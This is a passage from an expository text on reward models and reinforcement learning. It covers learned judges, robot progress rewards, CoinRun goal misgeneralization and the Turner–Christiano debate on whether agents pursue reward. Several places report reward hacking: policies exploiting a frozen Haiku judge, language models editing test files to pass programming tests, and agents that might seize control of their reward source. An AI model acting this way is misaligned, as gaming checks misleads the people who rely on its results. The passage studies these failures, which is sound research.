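R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training had not covered. R1 therefore went through several more training stages, ending with reinforcement learning in which rules scored the reasoning problems and two reward models scored general requests.

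The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, labeled each pair four times, with the answers in random order. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference and made sure the preferred answers were not longer overall. The reward model for safety learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe.

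DeepSeek used these models for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the policy got worse at programming contests. This supports the decision not to use the helpfulness reward model for reasoning tasks, but it is weaker evidence against a reward model trained to judge whether solutions are correct.

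The final round raised R1's score on Arena-Hard, a test of chat answers, from 75.6 to 92.3, but raised its AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. GPT-4 judges the answers in Arena-Hard, and DeepSeek had labeled its training pairs with Arena-Hard's judging prompt. Some of the gain may therefore come from matching the preferences of language-model judges.

### Rubrics and frozen judges

For tasks without an answer key, developers can ask an existing language model to judge each answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes several versions. Gunjal and colleagues had a strong model write a rubric, or list of criteria, in advance, and a language model then scored the answers against it. A rubric for a medical question might award points for the correct dose and for a warning about side effects. Jia and colleagues used a model that compares two pieces of writing.

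When the judge's weights are frozen, the policy is again the only network that learns. A rubric also lets people read the standard being applied, whereas a reward model gives only a single number. But good rubrics can require expert knowledge, and a policy can learn to exploit a frozen judge. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) found such exploitation in an experiment without a rubric, reported in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*.

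In one experiment, a policy had to write a plausible research abstract on any subject. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw this abstract next to a real one and had to pick which was real. Haiku's prompt stated that the real abstracts were medical or biomedical. The policy received a reward of 1 whenever Haiku picked the policy's abstract.

The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. When asked separately, Haiku usually classified abstracts like these as not biomedical, but its judgments during training did not penalize them for this.

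### A judge that learns alongside the policy

Bou and colleagues' alternative, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), keeps training the judge as the policy changes. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning for language models, closely related to GAIL. The data are questions with reference answers that contain no reasoning.

In each round, the policy writes its reasoning and an answer to each question. The judge receives the question and one answer, but never the reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer is a reference answer. Training the judge raises this probability for reference answers and lowers it for the policy's answers. The policy's only reward is this same probability, except that badly formatted answers get 0. GRPO then updates the policy.

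A judge that is too accurate gives every answer from the policy a score near 0, so its scores do little to separate better attempts from worse ones. The researchers therefore skipped most updates to the judge whenever its recent accuracy was above a threshold, such as 75%.

They expected the judge to rely on superficial clues at first and move on to more important ones as the policy improved. In multiplication, for example, a judge might start by checking the last digit. The product of 1,234 and 5,678 must end in 2, because 4 × 8 = 32. This check exposes many wrong answers at first, but it becomes useless once the policy always gets the last digit right, and the judge must then learn to use a different clue.

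In the abstract-writing experiment, the policy with a co-trained judge learned to write about biomedicine without being told to. Its abstracts became less varied at first, but their variety later recovered. The comparison with Haiku does not isolate the effect of continued training, because the judge's model and the form of the reward also differed.

### Multiplication, Countdown and chemistry

Bou and colleagues tested whether a learned judge could replace a checker by hiding the checker from RAL on three tasks with exact answers. In the first, the policy had to multiply two four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, it had to write a line of code that combines three or four given numbers into a target, using each number once. In the third, it had to convert SMILES, a text notation for molecules, into a chemical formula. Ethanol is CCO in SMILES, and its formula is C₂H₆O. SMILES leaves out most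 hydrogen atoms, so the policy had to work out how many there are.

All the models belonged to the Qwen3 family. The policies had 0.6 billion parameters for multiplication, 1.7 billion for Countdown-Code and 8 billion for chemistry. The table shows scores on new problems.

| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
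| Exact reward | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| Exact reward multiplied by a judge's score | 92.5% | 85.4% | 77.6% |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9% (4 billion) | 87.8% (32 billion) | 81.6% (32 billion) |

The Countdown-Code scores include partial credit of 0.2 for a readable but wrong submission, so they are somewhat higher than the share of correct solutions.

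On multiplication and Countdown-Code, RAL with a large enough judge performed as well as the methods trained with exact rewards. Its small leads are within the margin of error, and the researchers trained it for longer because it also had to learn the reward. They did not tune the settings much for any method.

RAL's lead over the exact reward is much larger in chemistry. The researchers suggest that the judge helps when all of the policy's attempts at a question are wrong. An exact reward then gives every attempt 0, so GRPO can't use them to improve the policy, while a judge can score a formula with one extra hydrogen above a wild guess. Consistent with this, they found usable differences between rewards in many more groups of attempts under RAL.

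This cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying the exact reward by a judge's score also gives 0 to every wrong answer, yet it scored almost 10 points higher than the exact reward alone. A handwritten rule could also have given partial credit for nearly correct formulas, for example by counting the wrong atoms. The researchers measured this but did not use it as a reward.

### Larger judges gave better rewards

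On Countdown-Code, the smaller judges stopped helping or made the policy worse as training continued. Training with a 14-billion-parameter judge worked almost as well as training with the exact reward, and a 32-billion-parameter judge, about 19 times the size of the policy, overtook the exact reward after 4,000 steps. In multiplication, the scores of larger judges also followed the size of the policy's errors more closely.

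In the summarization experiments, by contrast, reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as larger ones. One likely reason for the difference is that RAL's judges have to decide without writing out any steps. Checking the answer to a multiplication problem this way takes about as much arithmetic as calculating it, so judging is not obviously easier than generating. The larger judges make training more expensive, but developers can discard them afterward.

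### When copying the references is enough

Supervised fine-tuning failed almost completely at multiplication but beat every other method in chemistry. The reference answers contain no worked steps, so the fine-tuned models learned to answer immediately, whereas the reinforcement learning policies could reason first. Four-digit multiplication is hard without intermediate steps, but the chemistry result suggests that an 8-billion-parameter model can count atoms without them. The comparison therefore tests the value of written reasoning as well as that of a learned reward.

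Setlur et al. compared imitation with reinforcement learning on more equal terms, because their imitation methods copied complete worked solutions. Their verifier-based methods used labels marking which of the model's own solutions were correct. If the amount of training data grows in proportion to the maximum solution length H, the advantage of the verifier-based methods grows roughly as √H, so quadrupling both would roughly double it.

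The proof requires that the base model's correct solutions vary widely, for instance in length and style, and that the model has a reasonable chance of doing clearly better than its own average. Much of what a model learns by copying varied solutions has nothing to do with correctness. When the solutions vary little, imitation can do better.

RAL needs no correctness labels for the policy's answers, so the proof does not apply to it directly. But both results suggest that imitation is a serious alternative when good solutions are short and similar. Supervised fine-tuning is worth trying before training a judge.

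### Grant abstracts that experts could not pick out

Bou and colleagues then tried a task with no answer key, in which a policy with 32 billion parameters had to write the abstract of a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) research grant from its title alone. The judge had 235 billion parameters and learned from about 20,000 real abstracts. To keep the judge from forgetting the policy's earlier tricks, they also trained it on abstracts the policy had written earlier in training.

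For the evaluation, people who had or were pursuing a PhD in a biomedical field saw a real abstract and a generated one with the same title and tried to identify the generated one. Five language models did the same. The table shows how often they chose wrongly, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Writer of the abstract | Language models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |
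| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| The policy before RAL | At most 4% | 44% |
| The policy after supervised fine-tuning | 4% | Not tested |
| The policy after RAL | 35% | 55% |

The language-model evaluators show a large improvement. The human results are less clear, because the untrained policy already fooled people 44% of the time and the trained policy's result has a 9-point margin of error. The three commercial models were only prompted, while RAL had learned from thousands of real abstracts. Supervised fine-tuning is the fairer comparison because it used the same abstracts, but people did not evaluate its output.

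Training was also unstable. The policy's success at fooling the evaluators repeatedly dropped and recovered.

### RARO and rePIRL

RARO (Cai et al., 2025) uses a single model as both policy and judge. The judge receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer, unlabeled, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. On a version of Countdown, RARO scored 54.4%, compared with 57.7% for an exact reward and 40.7% for supervised fine-tuning. The gap from the exact reward was larger on DeepMath, a collection of harder mathematics problems where checking an answer often means solving the problem again. There, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5% with RARO and 66.2% with the exact reward. RARO also worked for poetry. GPT-5 rated its poems above an expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

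Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, learn a reward for every token instead of only for the finished answer. The method follows guided cost learning, the predecessor of AIRL, and uses complete solutions written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as demonstrations. The main experiments added the learned reward, at a weight of 0.05 or 0.1, to a reward for correct answers. Across five mathematics tests, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 33.5% with both rewards, compared with 31.7% with the correctness reward alone. When the researchers removed the correctness reward from the policy's training, the learned reward still improved the base model by 13.6 percentage points on one test.

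### Correctness or resemblance

RAL's judge scores answers by whether they look like references, not by whether they are correct. In multiplication, only correct answers look like references. A perfect judge given equal numbers of reference and generated answers scores them by the same formula as GAIL's discriminator, with references in place of the expert's actions. The references always contain the correct product, so if the policy finds it 60% of the time, the correct product scores 1 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.625 and any wrong answer scores 0. If the policy generates two correct and two wrong answers, GRPO turns rewards of 0.625, 0, 0 and 0.625 into advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, as it would with a checker.

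When a question has several correct answers, a learned judge can score them differently. Suppose a Countdown puzzle has two solutions, and the references use the first 80% of the time while the policy uses it 20% of the time. A perfect judge scores the first solution 0.8 and the second 0.2, although both are correct. The references came from GPT-5.5, so the policy would get a higher reward for solving puzzles the way GPT-5.5 does. At the end of training, the judge could still tell the policy's answers from the references, and Bou and colleagues think such differences may be part of the reason.

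The judge's prompt for multiplication also described the references as exact products, and its prompt for Countdown-Code listed the rules of a valid solution. These two experiments show that a judge can learn to apply a criterion stated in its prompt, but they are weaker evidence that it can infer one from examples. The chemistry prompt gave only the question and labeled the correct answers as references, so chemistry is the best test of inference among the three tasks. RAL did well on it, and the judge's scores tended to fall as the number of wrong atoms rose.

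A generated grant abstract can resemble real ones without being good. Real abstracts often report preliminary findings, and the policy learned to include them. One generated abstract describes a kidney treatment that had already worked better in mice than the leading drug in development. The policy had seen only a title, so it had made up the experiment. The reward did not discourage this, because the judge had no information about which experiments had taken place. The researchers propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge.

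Another way to test what a judge has learned is to freeze it and use it to train a new policy. GAIL's discriminator would be of little use for this, but RAL's multiplication judge may do better. Its accuracy fell almost to chance as the policy improved, but its scores still tended to be lower for answers with larger errors. Wu and colleagues ran this test with rePIRL. When they used the frozen reward to train a new policy on different mathematics problems, it worked about as well as a correctness reward. However, the frozen reward had itself been trained with some information about correctness, because they had used a checker to sort the first policy's solutions into good and bad examples.

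## Robot reward models score progress from video

A simulator records where every object is, so a rule can often compute the reward. A real robot has only camera images and readings from its own body, and no simple program can tell from the images whether a towel is folded. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) reports that researchers who train real robots by reinforcement learning have therefore asked people to label each episode, or have written reward rules by hand and tuned them by trial and error.

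In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to replace this work with a single reward model for many tasks and robots. They started with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the internet. They trained it further to take an instruction and a video of a robot and score how far the task has progressed.

A progress score can guide a robot before it first succeeds at a task. Lee and colleagues also found progress scores easier to learn than yes-or-no judgments of success. In simulation, policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true reward, while policies trained on learned success judgments did much worse.

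Vision-language models without this extra training make too many mistakes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task in which such a model often predicted success too early. The policy learned to collect these false rewards and never completed the task. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 robot videos, using a scale from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). GPT-5's scores were off by 0.81 points on average. Their own 8-billion-parameter model, RoboReward, had the lowest average error, 0.67 points.

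### Labels from successful videos

Most robot videos show successful demonstrations because people recorded them to train policies by imitation. A reward model also has to recognize partial success and failure, and scoring every frame by hand would be slow.

The simplest way to label progress in a video is by elapsed time. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took videos from 24 data sources and sampled 11 frames from each, evenly spaced from start to finish. They labeled progress as 0 at the first frame, 0.5 at the middle one and 1 at the last. They also trained separate models to judge whether a task was complete and which of two frames was closer to the goal.

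RoboReward gives one score to a whole episode. To create failures, Lee and colleagues kept successful videos and changed the instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf and a failure at cleaning the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Another model checked the new labels, and the training data included real failures that people had scored. Training a 4-billion-parameter version without the altered instructions and shortened videos raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45.

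*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines time-based progress labels with comparisons. The researchers trained the model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. In a successful video, the progress label rises with the frame number. The researchers also played parts of videos backward, with falling labels, so that the model would learn what undoing a task looks like. Videos paired with the wrong instruction got a label of 0.

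A failed attempt is harder to label, since the robot may have almost finished before dropping the object. Robometer therefore learns to predict which of two videos completes the task better, so a failure only has to rank below a success. On videos from new scenes, the researchers measured how well the scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relationship. Training on time labels alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts in the comparisons raised it to 0.64.

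### Improving policies that sometimes succeed

All three groups used their scores to improve policies that had already learned from demonstrations. The table shows success rates.

| Reward model | Task | Before | After | Same training with another reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | Real robot, moving a toy monkey | 5% | 50% | 75% (human labels) |
| RoboReward | Real robot, opening a drawer | 10% | 80% | 90% (human labels) |
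| Robometer | Real robot, one-stage task | 20% | 85% | 55% (RoboReward) |
| Robometer | Real robot, two-stage task | 20% | 70% | 20% (RoboReward) |
| Large Reward Models | Simulated tasks | 55.6% | 58.9% | 60.7% (simulator's reward) |

The real-robot improvements are large, but each figure comes from only 20 trials. A success rate of 50% in 20 trials has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the gaps between RoboReward and human labels are less certain. The gain for Large Reward Models is 3.3 percentage points, close to the variation between evaluation runs (standard deviations of 3.3 points before training and 2.2 after). That gain also comes from a single trained policy.

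Liang and colleagues found that the smaller version of RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended episodes early and reinforced the mistake. Wu, Yuan and colleagues tested the larger version in simulation, where it lowered the success rate to 53.4%, while Robometer raised it to 57.4%. In all of these comparisons, the best learned reward was the one the researchers had built themselves.

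Lee and colleagues also checked whether more accurate reward models train better policies. Across three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on recorded videos correlated at 0.83 with the final performance of the policy it trained. Shang and colleagues had found correlations below 0.4 for language models. The correlation may be higher for robots because Lee and colleagues compared a base model with checkpoints from its own training, which differ greatly in accuracy, whereas Shang and colleagues compared 13 separate reward models.

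### RoboStep and 75 simulated tasks

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) reported much worse results for these models in *RoboStep*. They trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT.

RoboStep scores progress with a program instead of asking a vision-language model for a score. Before training, GPT-5.5 divides the task into steps, such as reaching a peg, grasping it, aligning it with a hole and inserting it, and writes the program, which rewards progress within each step. During training, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks camera images to decide whether the current step is finished. If it is, the policy gets a one-time bonus and starts receiving the next step's reward. The policy also receives the number of the current step as an input.

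| Reward used for training | Average result |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rewards | 67.0% |
| RoboStep, with simulator rules deciding when a step is finished | 58.8% |
| RoboStep, with the visual step checker | 49.0% |
| Bonuses for finished steps only | 11.8% |
| Reward for finishing the whole task only | 8.8% |
| RoboReward | 8.1% |
| Large Reward Models (progress score) | 6.5% |
| Robometer | 4.4% |

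These averages combine success rates on 69 tasks with a different measure on the other six, which involve cloth, rope or water and come from a benchmark called SoftGym. SoftGym measures how far the policy gets from the starting state toward the best possible result, so the score is negative when the policy leaves things worse than at the start. Robometer, for example, averaged −0.2% on cloth and rope, and another progress model averaged −23.9% on water. Leaving out the six SoftGym tasks barely changes the overall ranking. The averages would then be about 68% for the benchmarks' rewards, 50% for RoboStep with the visual checker, 8% for RoboReward and 4% for Robometer.

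A competing method's developers ran this comparison, and it tests the other models outside their main use. RoboReward and Robometer had their best results with policies that already succeeded some of the time. RoboReward was built to score an episode once at the end, but here it gave a new score every 10 time steps. Even a reward for actually finishing the task led to only 8.8%, so learning from scratch with little guidance accounts for much of the difficulty, in addition to scoring errors.

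RoboStep also had more information than the competing models, which had only images. Its step-by-step rewards use object positions and other data from the simulator, and a rule based on the same data decides when to consult the visual checker. On ten of the tasks, RoboStep succeeded 92.2% of the time when simulator rules ended each step, but at most 31.4% when it consulted the checker at fixed intervals instead. Bonuses for finished steps gave only 11.8% by themselves, so most of RoboStep's advantage probably depends on the detailed rewards that the simulator makes possible.

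The form of the reward differed too. RoboReward and Robometer supplied the progress score itself at every time step, so a robot that stopped halfway for 100 steps could collect 0.5 each time, or 50 in total. RoboStep mainly rewards the change in progress,

γφ(now) − φ(one step earlier)

where φ measures progress within the current step. With γ = 0.99, stopping halfway for 100 steps would earn about −0.5. This is similar to the reward shaping used in the corridor example, and some of the gap may come from this choice instead of from the quality of the scores.

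Liang and colleagues had also trained policies from scratch on two simulated tasks, using rewards from a version of Robometer trained on other tasks from the same simulator. These policies learned two to four times faster than policies rewarded only for success. Robometer's low score in the RoboStep comparison therefore doesn't rule out using progress scores to train a policy from scratch.

### Elapsed time is a poor measure of progress

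Zhang, Yi and colleagues think the underlying problem is the single progress score. Suppose a robot spends the first six seconds of a ten-second video finding the corner of a towel. With labels based on time, the task is 60% complete before the robot has made a fold. If a faster robot reached the same state after two seconds, that state could get a different label.

A single image may also lack the information needed to judge progress. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must pick up several objects in turn. The first and second pickups look almost the same but represent different amounts of progress, so the model must track what the robot has already done. Checking a single step is a narrower task, such as determining whether the gripper is holding the cube.

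To isolate the benefit of separate steps, the researchers used the same reward programs on 18 tasks, either one step at a time or all at once. They used simulator rules to determine when each step was finished. The average over the three benchmarks was 67.8% with one step at a time and 42.8% with all steps at once.

Keeping track of steps also helped robots recover from accidents. In 200 simulated episodes, the researchers made the robot drop an object or moved the target partway through. When the visual checker could move the step number back, the policy completed the task 76.0% of the time, compared with 1.5% when the number could only go up. The policy had not been trained to recover.

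Wrongly accepting unfinished steps does more harm than wrongly rejecting finished ones. When the researchers made the checker accept 30% of unfinished steps, the success rate fell from 94.0% to 21.8%. Rejecting 30% of finished steps lowered it only to 66.0%, because the checker could accept the step later.

Another experiment supports the criticism of progress scores, though it too comes from researchers proposing a competing method. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained policies on scores from Robo-Dopamine, a progress model. The policies earned high scores but solved neither of two simulated tasks. On 400 real-robot recordings, Robo-Dopamine's scores often stayed high after the robot dropped something or got stuck, and they separated successes from failures worse than chance. Robometer's scores ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about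 93% of the time, close to the 95% for the researchers' own method. Unlike Robo-Dopamine, Robometer was trained on comparisons with failed attempts, which may explain the difference.

### Choosing which attempts to copy

The usual alternative is behavioral cloning, which trains a robot policy directly on demonstrations. It needs no reward, but someone usually has to demonstrate each new task. Cloning also copies mistakes, so it can't use a robot's own failures without some way of sorting them.

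Reward models can be used to select training data for a robot policy. Wu, Yuan and colleagues recorded 60 attempts by an imitation-trained policy on each of four real-world tasks and scored them with a reward model. They included several copies of the highest-scoring attempts in the training data, cut others off shortly after the point where they scored highest, and discarded the rest. They then trained the policy on this data with ordinary behavioral cloning.

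| Task | Before | With the original vision-language model's scores | With Large Reward Models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The specialized scores improved performance on all four tasks, while the original model's scores made it worse on two. Wrong scores are less dangerous here than in reinforcement learning, because the policy copies a fixed set of attempts and cannot search for new ways to exploit the errors. The experiment does not show whether the model's scores worked better than having a person sort 60 attempts into successes and failures, which could be done in a few minutes.

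Liang and colleagues also used Robometer's scores to select useful clips from unlabeled recordings of a two-armed robot. On two tasks, policies trained on these clips succeeded 4.5 times as often, on average, as policies trained on clips chosen by the best alternative method. The other methods selected clips of the right task but included more failed attempts.

### Failures and new tasks

A shared reward model could save the most work if it let robots learn from failures and take on new tasks without new demonstrations. There is fairly good evidence that such a model can help robots learn from failures. Recordings of failed attempts improved Robometer's rankings, and its scores helped policies learn from a mix of good and poor demonstrations on a type of robot that was not in Robometer's training data.

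The evidence is narrower for new tasks. RoboReward had not been trained on the monkey or drawer task in the test settings, and nobody provided new demonstrations. But the policies already succeeded 5% to 10% of the time because they had learned from demonstrations of other tasks. A reward model can make those rare successes more common, but it can do little for a policy that never comes close to succeeding. The researchers also did not test whether people could have produced a better policy by spending the same hours demonstrating the new task.

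Towel folding remains difficult to judge. Liang and colleagues tested whether Robometer could detect failures on seven real tasks. Its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector, averaged 0.81 but was only 0.58 on towel folding, where a method based on the policy's own uncertainty had the same score. Some failures are also invisible to a camera at first. For example, Robometer cannot detect that a robot has a weak grip on an object until the object starts to slip.

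## CoinRun agents showed that a policy can pursue something other than its reward

Most of the reward models described so far approximated a reward that nobody could write down, and their errors could cause policies trained on them to learn the wrong behavior. In experiments with the video game CoinRun, agents failed even though the reward was simple and correct. They learned to collect the coin reliably, but ran past it when researchers moved it.

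### A coin that was always on the right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of the level, and the only reward comes from collecting the coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill on contact.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels with PPO, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

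Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it were maximizing a different reward from the one it trained on. An agent that dies or gets stuck has failed in a more ordinary way, because its skills did not carry over.

In a 2023 replication in *CoinRun*, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin was placed at random. This is weak evidence that the agent was seeking the coin, because a character running right often hits it by accident. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

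Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher shares reduced it further. At 2%, the incentive to seek the coin is tiny. The coin was worth 10 points, so if an agent that ignores it still gets it 55.5% of the time in those levels, the agent loses at most 0.02 × 0.445 × 10 ≈ 0.09 points per level on average, less than 1% of the reward.

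Agents can learn to seek the coin even when its position varies only modestly during training. Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

### How many unusual levels are enough

The 2% figure does not apply to every game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) trained agents in three simple maze games. In one, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Standard training produced mice that went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. A second game also needed about 10%, and the third about 1%.

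They also proved that rare exceptions may not help. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in at most a share ε of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner can be such a policy. With exceptions in 1% of levels, it loses at most 0.01 on average. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce this policy, but it did in the experiments.

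One remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the policy's shortfall from the best possible return in each level. If the best policy gets a return of 1 in a level with cheese in the middle of the maze, a mouse that ignores the cheese and gets nothing has a regret of 1. Training more often on high-regret levels therefore gives the agent practice on the exceptions that are rare in standard training. In the cheese game, every regret-based method tested worked even when only 1% of training levels were such exceptions.

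Regret is hard to measure because it depends on the best possible return, which is often unknown. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated that return exactly, their most flexible method avoided most of the problem, even when only one level in 100,000 was an exception. When they estimated it from the best result so far, the same method did worse than standard training in a game about keys and chests. The estimates were poor because high scores were rare in the game's unusual levels.

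### The actor and the critic learned different things

PPO trains a critic along with the policy. Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun critic's predictions for 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there, but this one passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the same reward, being near the wall for the critic and moving right for the actor.

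Learning a reward model instead of a policy from these levels alone would not have resolved the ambiguity, because the coin and the wall always appeared together.

It can also be hard to predict which substitute goal an agent will learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, so they had learned to pursue the color more than the shape.

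Saying that a network "pursues" something can suggest more than the evidence shows. Langosco and colleagues define the term by comparing two explanations of the behavior, one that treats the network as an agent trying to reach some goal and one that treats it as a device that responds to its surroundings by fixed rules. They count a case as goal misgeneralization if the agent explanation makes the behavior more probable and the reward is low. In a small grid world, their test assigned the agent explanation a probability of 99.99% for paths that led to the goal's old position and about 7% for mostly random paths. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it does not show how the network works inside.

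### Why a correct reward leaves the policy open

In policy-gradient training, the reward determines how the weights change, but it need not be an input to the network. The CoinRun policy received only the image on the screen. During training, "go to the coin" and "go right" led to the same place and earned the same 10 points, so the reward did not favor either rule. Which rule the network learned depended on other factors, such as how easy each was to learn.

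Several policies can earn the same reward in training, just as several reward functions can explain the same behavior in inverse reinforcement learning. The remedy in both cases is data from situations where the possibilities differ.

This is one reason researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, study policies as well as rewards. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, divide the work into two problems:

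- Outer alignment means providing rewards that correctly specify what the designers want.
- Inner alignment means ensuring that the policy learns desirable goals of its own.

A policy's goal here means an outcome that the policy consistently favors, choosing its behavior by predicting whether it will lead to that outcome. CoinRun's reward passes the outer test if the designers wanted the agent to get the coin. The agent is a rough example of inner failure because nobody has shown that it predicts outcomes. A simple habit of moving right would produce much the same behavior.

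Ngo and colleagues expect policies to learn whatever goals are most consistently correlated with reward, and they describe three ways this can go wrong. First, the reward may contain the same mistake across many tasks, as when people approve of convincing but false answers. The other two can happen even when the reward is not flawed. The policy may learn to aim at the feedback process itself, for instance at the number a supervisor records, or at something irrelevant that accompanied the reward throughout training, as in CoinRun.

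In practice, goal misgeneralization can be hard to tell apart from a badly specified reward. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French, which its developers welcomed. It also gave competent answers to questions about committing crimes, which they had not intended. Ngo and colleagues cite a conjecture by Shah and colleagues that the crime answers came from goal misgeneralization. Testing this would require checking how the reward model scored such answers.

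### Whether agents want reward

Even if a policy does not pursue what its designers rewarded, it might pursue reward itself. Some researchers feared that a capable agent would seize control of whatever produced its reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents, because reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and is not something the agent automatically wants.

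Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognizing trash and grasping it. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. It could change its own future behavior by pressing the button, but training has never strengthened any tendency to seek button presses. A robot that cares about putting trash away would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could make the robot care about something else instead.

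Turner argues that training selects equally for high reward and for everything that accompanies it, in reply to the objection that selecting for high reward should produce agents that want reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for high reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people care more about food and friendship than about how many descendants they have.

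Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs require the agent to explore thoroughly. Turner points out that a real agent cannot try everything. For example, a person who never takes cocaine does not learn to seek it, however rewarding it would be.

The CoinRun result fits Turner's account but is a weak test of it. The agent had no concept of reward and no way to tamper with its own, so the experiment could not show whether a more capable agent would seek reward.

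Christiano, who led the backflip experiment, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He argued that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world can predict which actions will earn reward. If a supervisor sometimes rewards a room that only looks clean, an agent that picks actions by their expected reward will earn more than one that tries to clean the room, so training should favor the pursuit of reward over time. Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, replied that an agent might learn to care about the task first, while doing the task and earning reward still coincided, and that other pressures in training could outweigh a slightly higher reward.

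### Agents that plan over reward or adapt to it

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. A model-free method learns from results without predicting what the environment will do. MuZero makes such predictions, and its search favors moves with high predicted reward and value, so in that sense the search optimizes reward.

Even a model-free method can train a network that adapts to reward, if the network receives past rewards as an input. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers. One gives a reward half the time and the other never does, and the two occasionally swap. A network with no memory can only learn to prefer one lever, and needs retraining after a swap. If the network also receives its recent rewards, it can learn when to change levers, and can then do so with its weights fixed.

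For example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the levers swapped just before a run of losses. The odds of a swap start at 1 to 19. Each loss doubles them, because the good lever loses half the time and the bad one always loses. After four losses the odds are 16 to 19, so staying is still better. After five they are 32 to 19, so changing levers is better. REINFORCE can train a network to behave this way, although REINFORCE does no planning and has no model of the levers.

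Limiting Turner's conclusion to model-free training is therefore not enough to protect it. The conclusion depends on whether the trained network can represent reward and whether doing so helped during training. The lever example does not prove that such an agent would value reward for its own sake, because the agent uses reward as evidence about which lever is better and has no chance to tamper with the rewards.

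Reward hacking is also different from pursuing reward. Language models sometimes pass programming tests by editing the test files instead of solving the problem. Training can strengthen this trick, just as it strengthened running right, without the model representing its reward. A model that abandoned its task to change the recorded score would be clearer evidence against Turner. The distinction is not sharp, because Turner defines a "reward optimizer" by its choices. A model that reliably chooses reward over doing the task, when it can't have both, counts as one regardless of its internal workings.

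### Language models that know about graders

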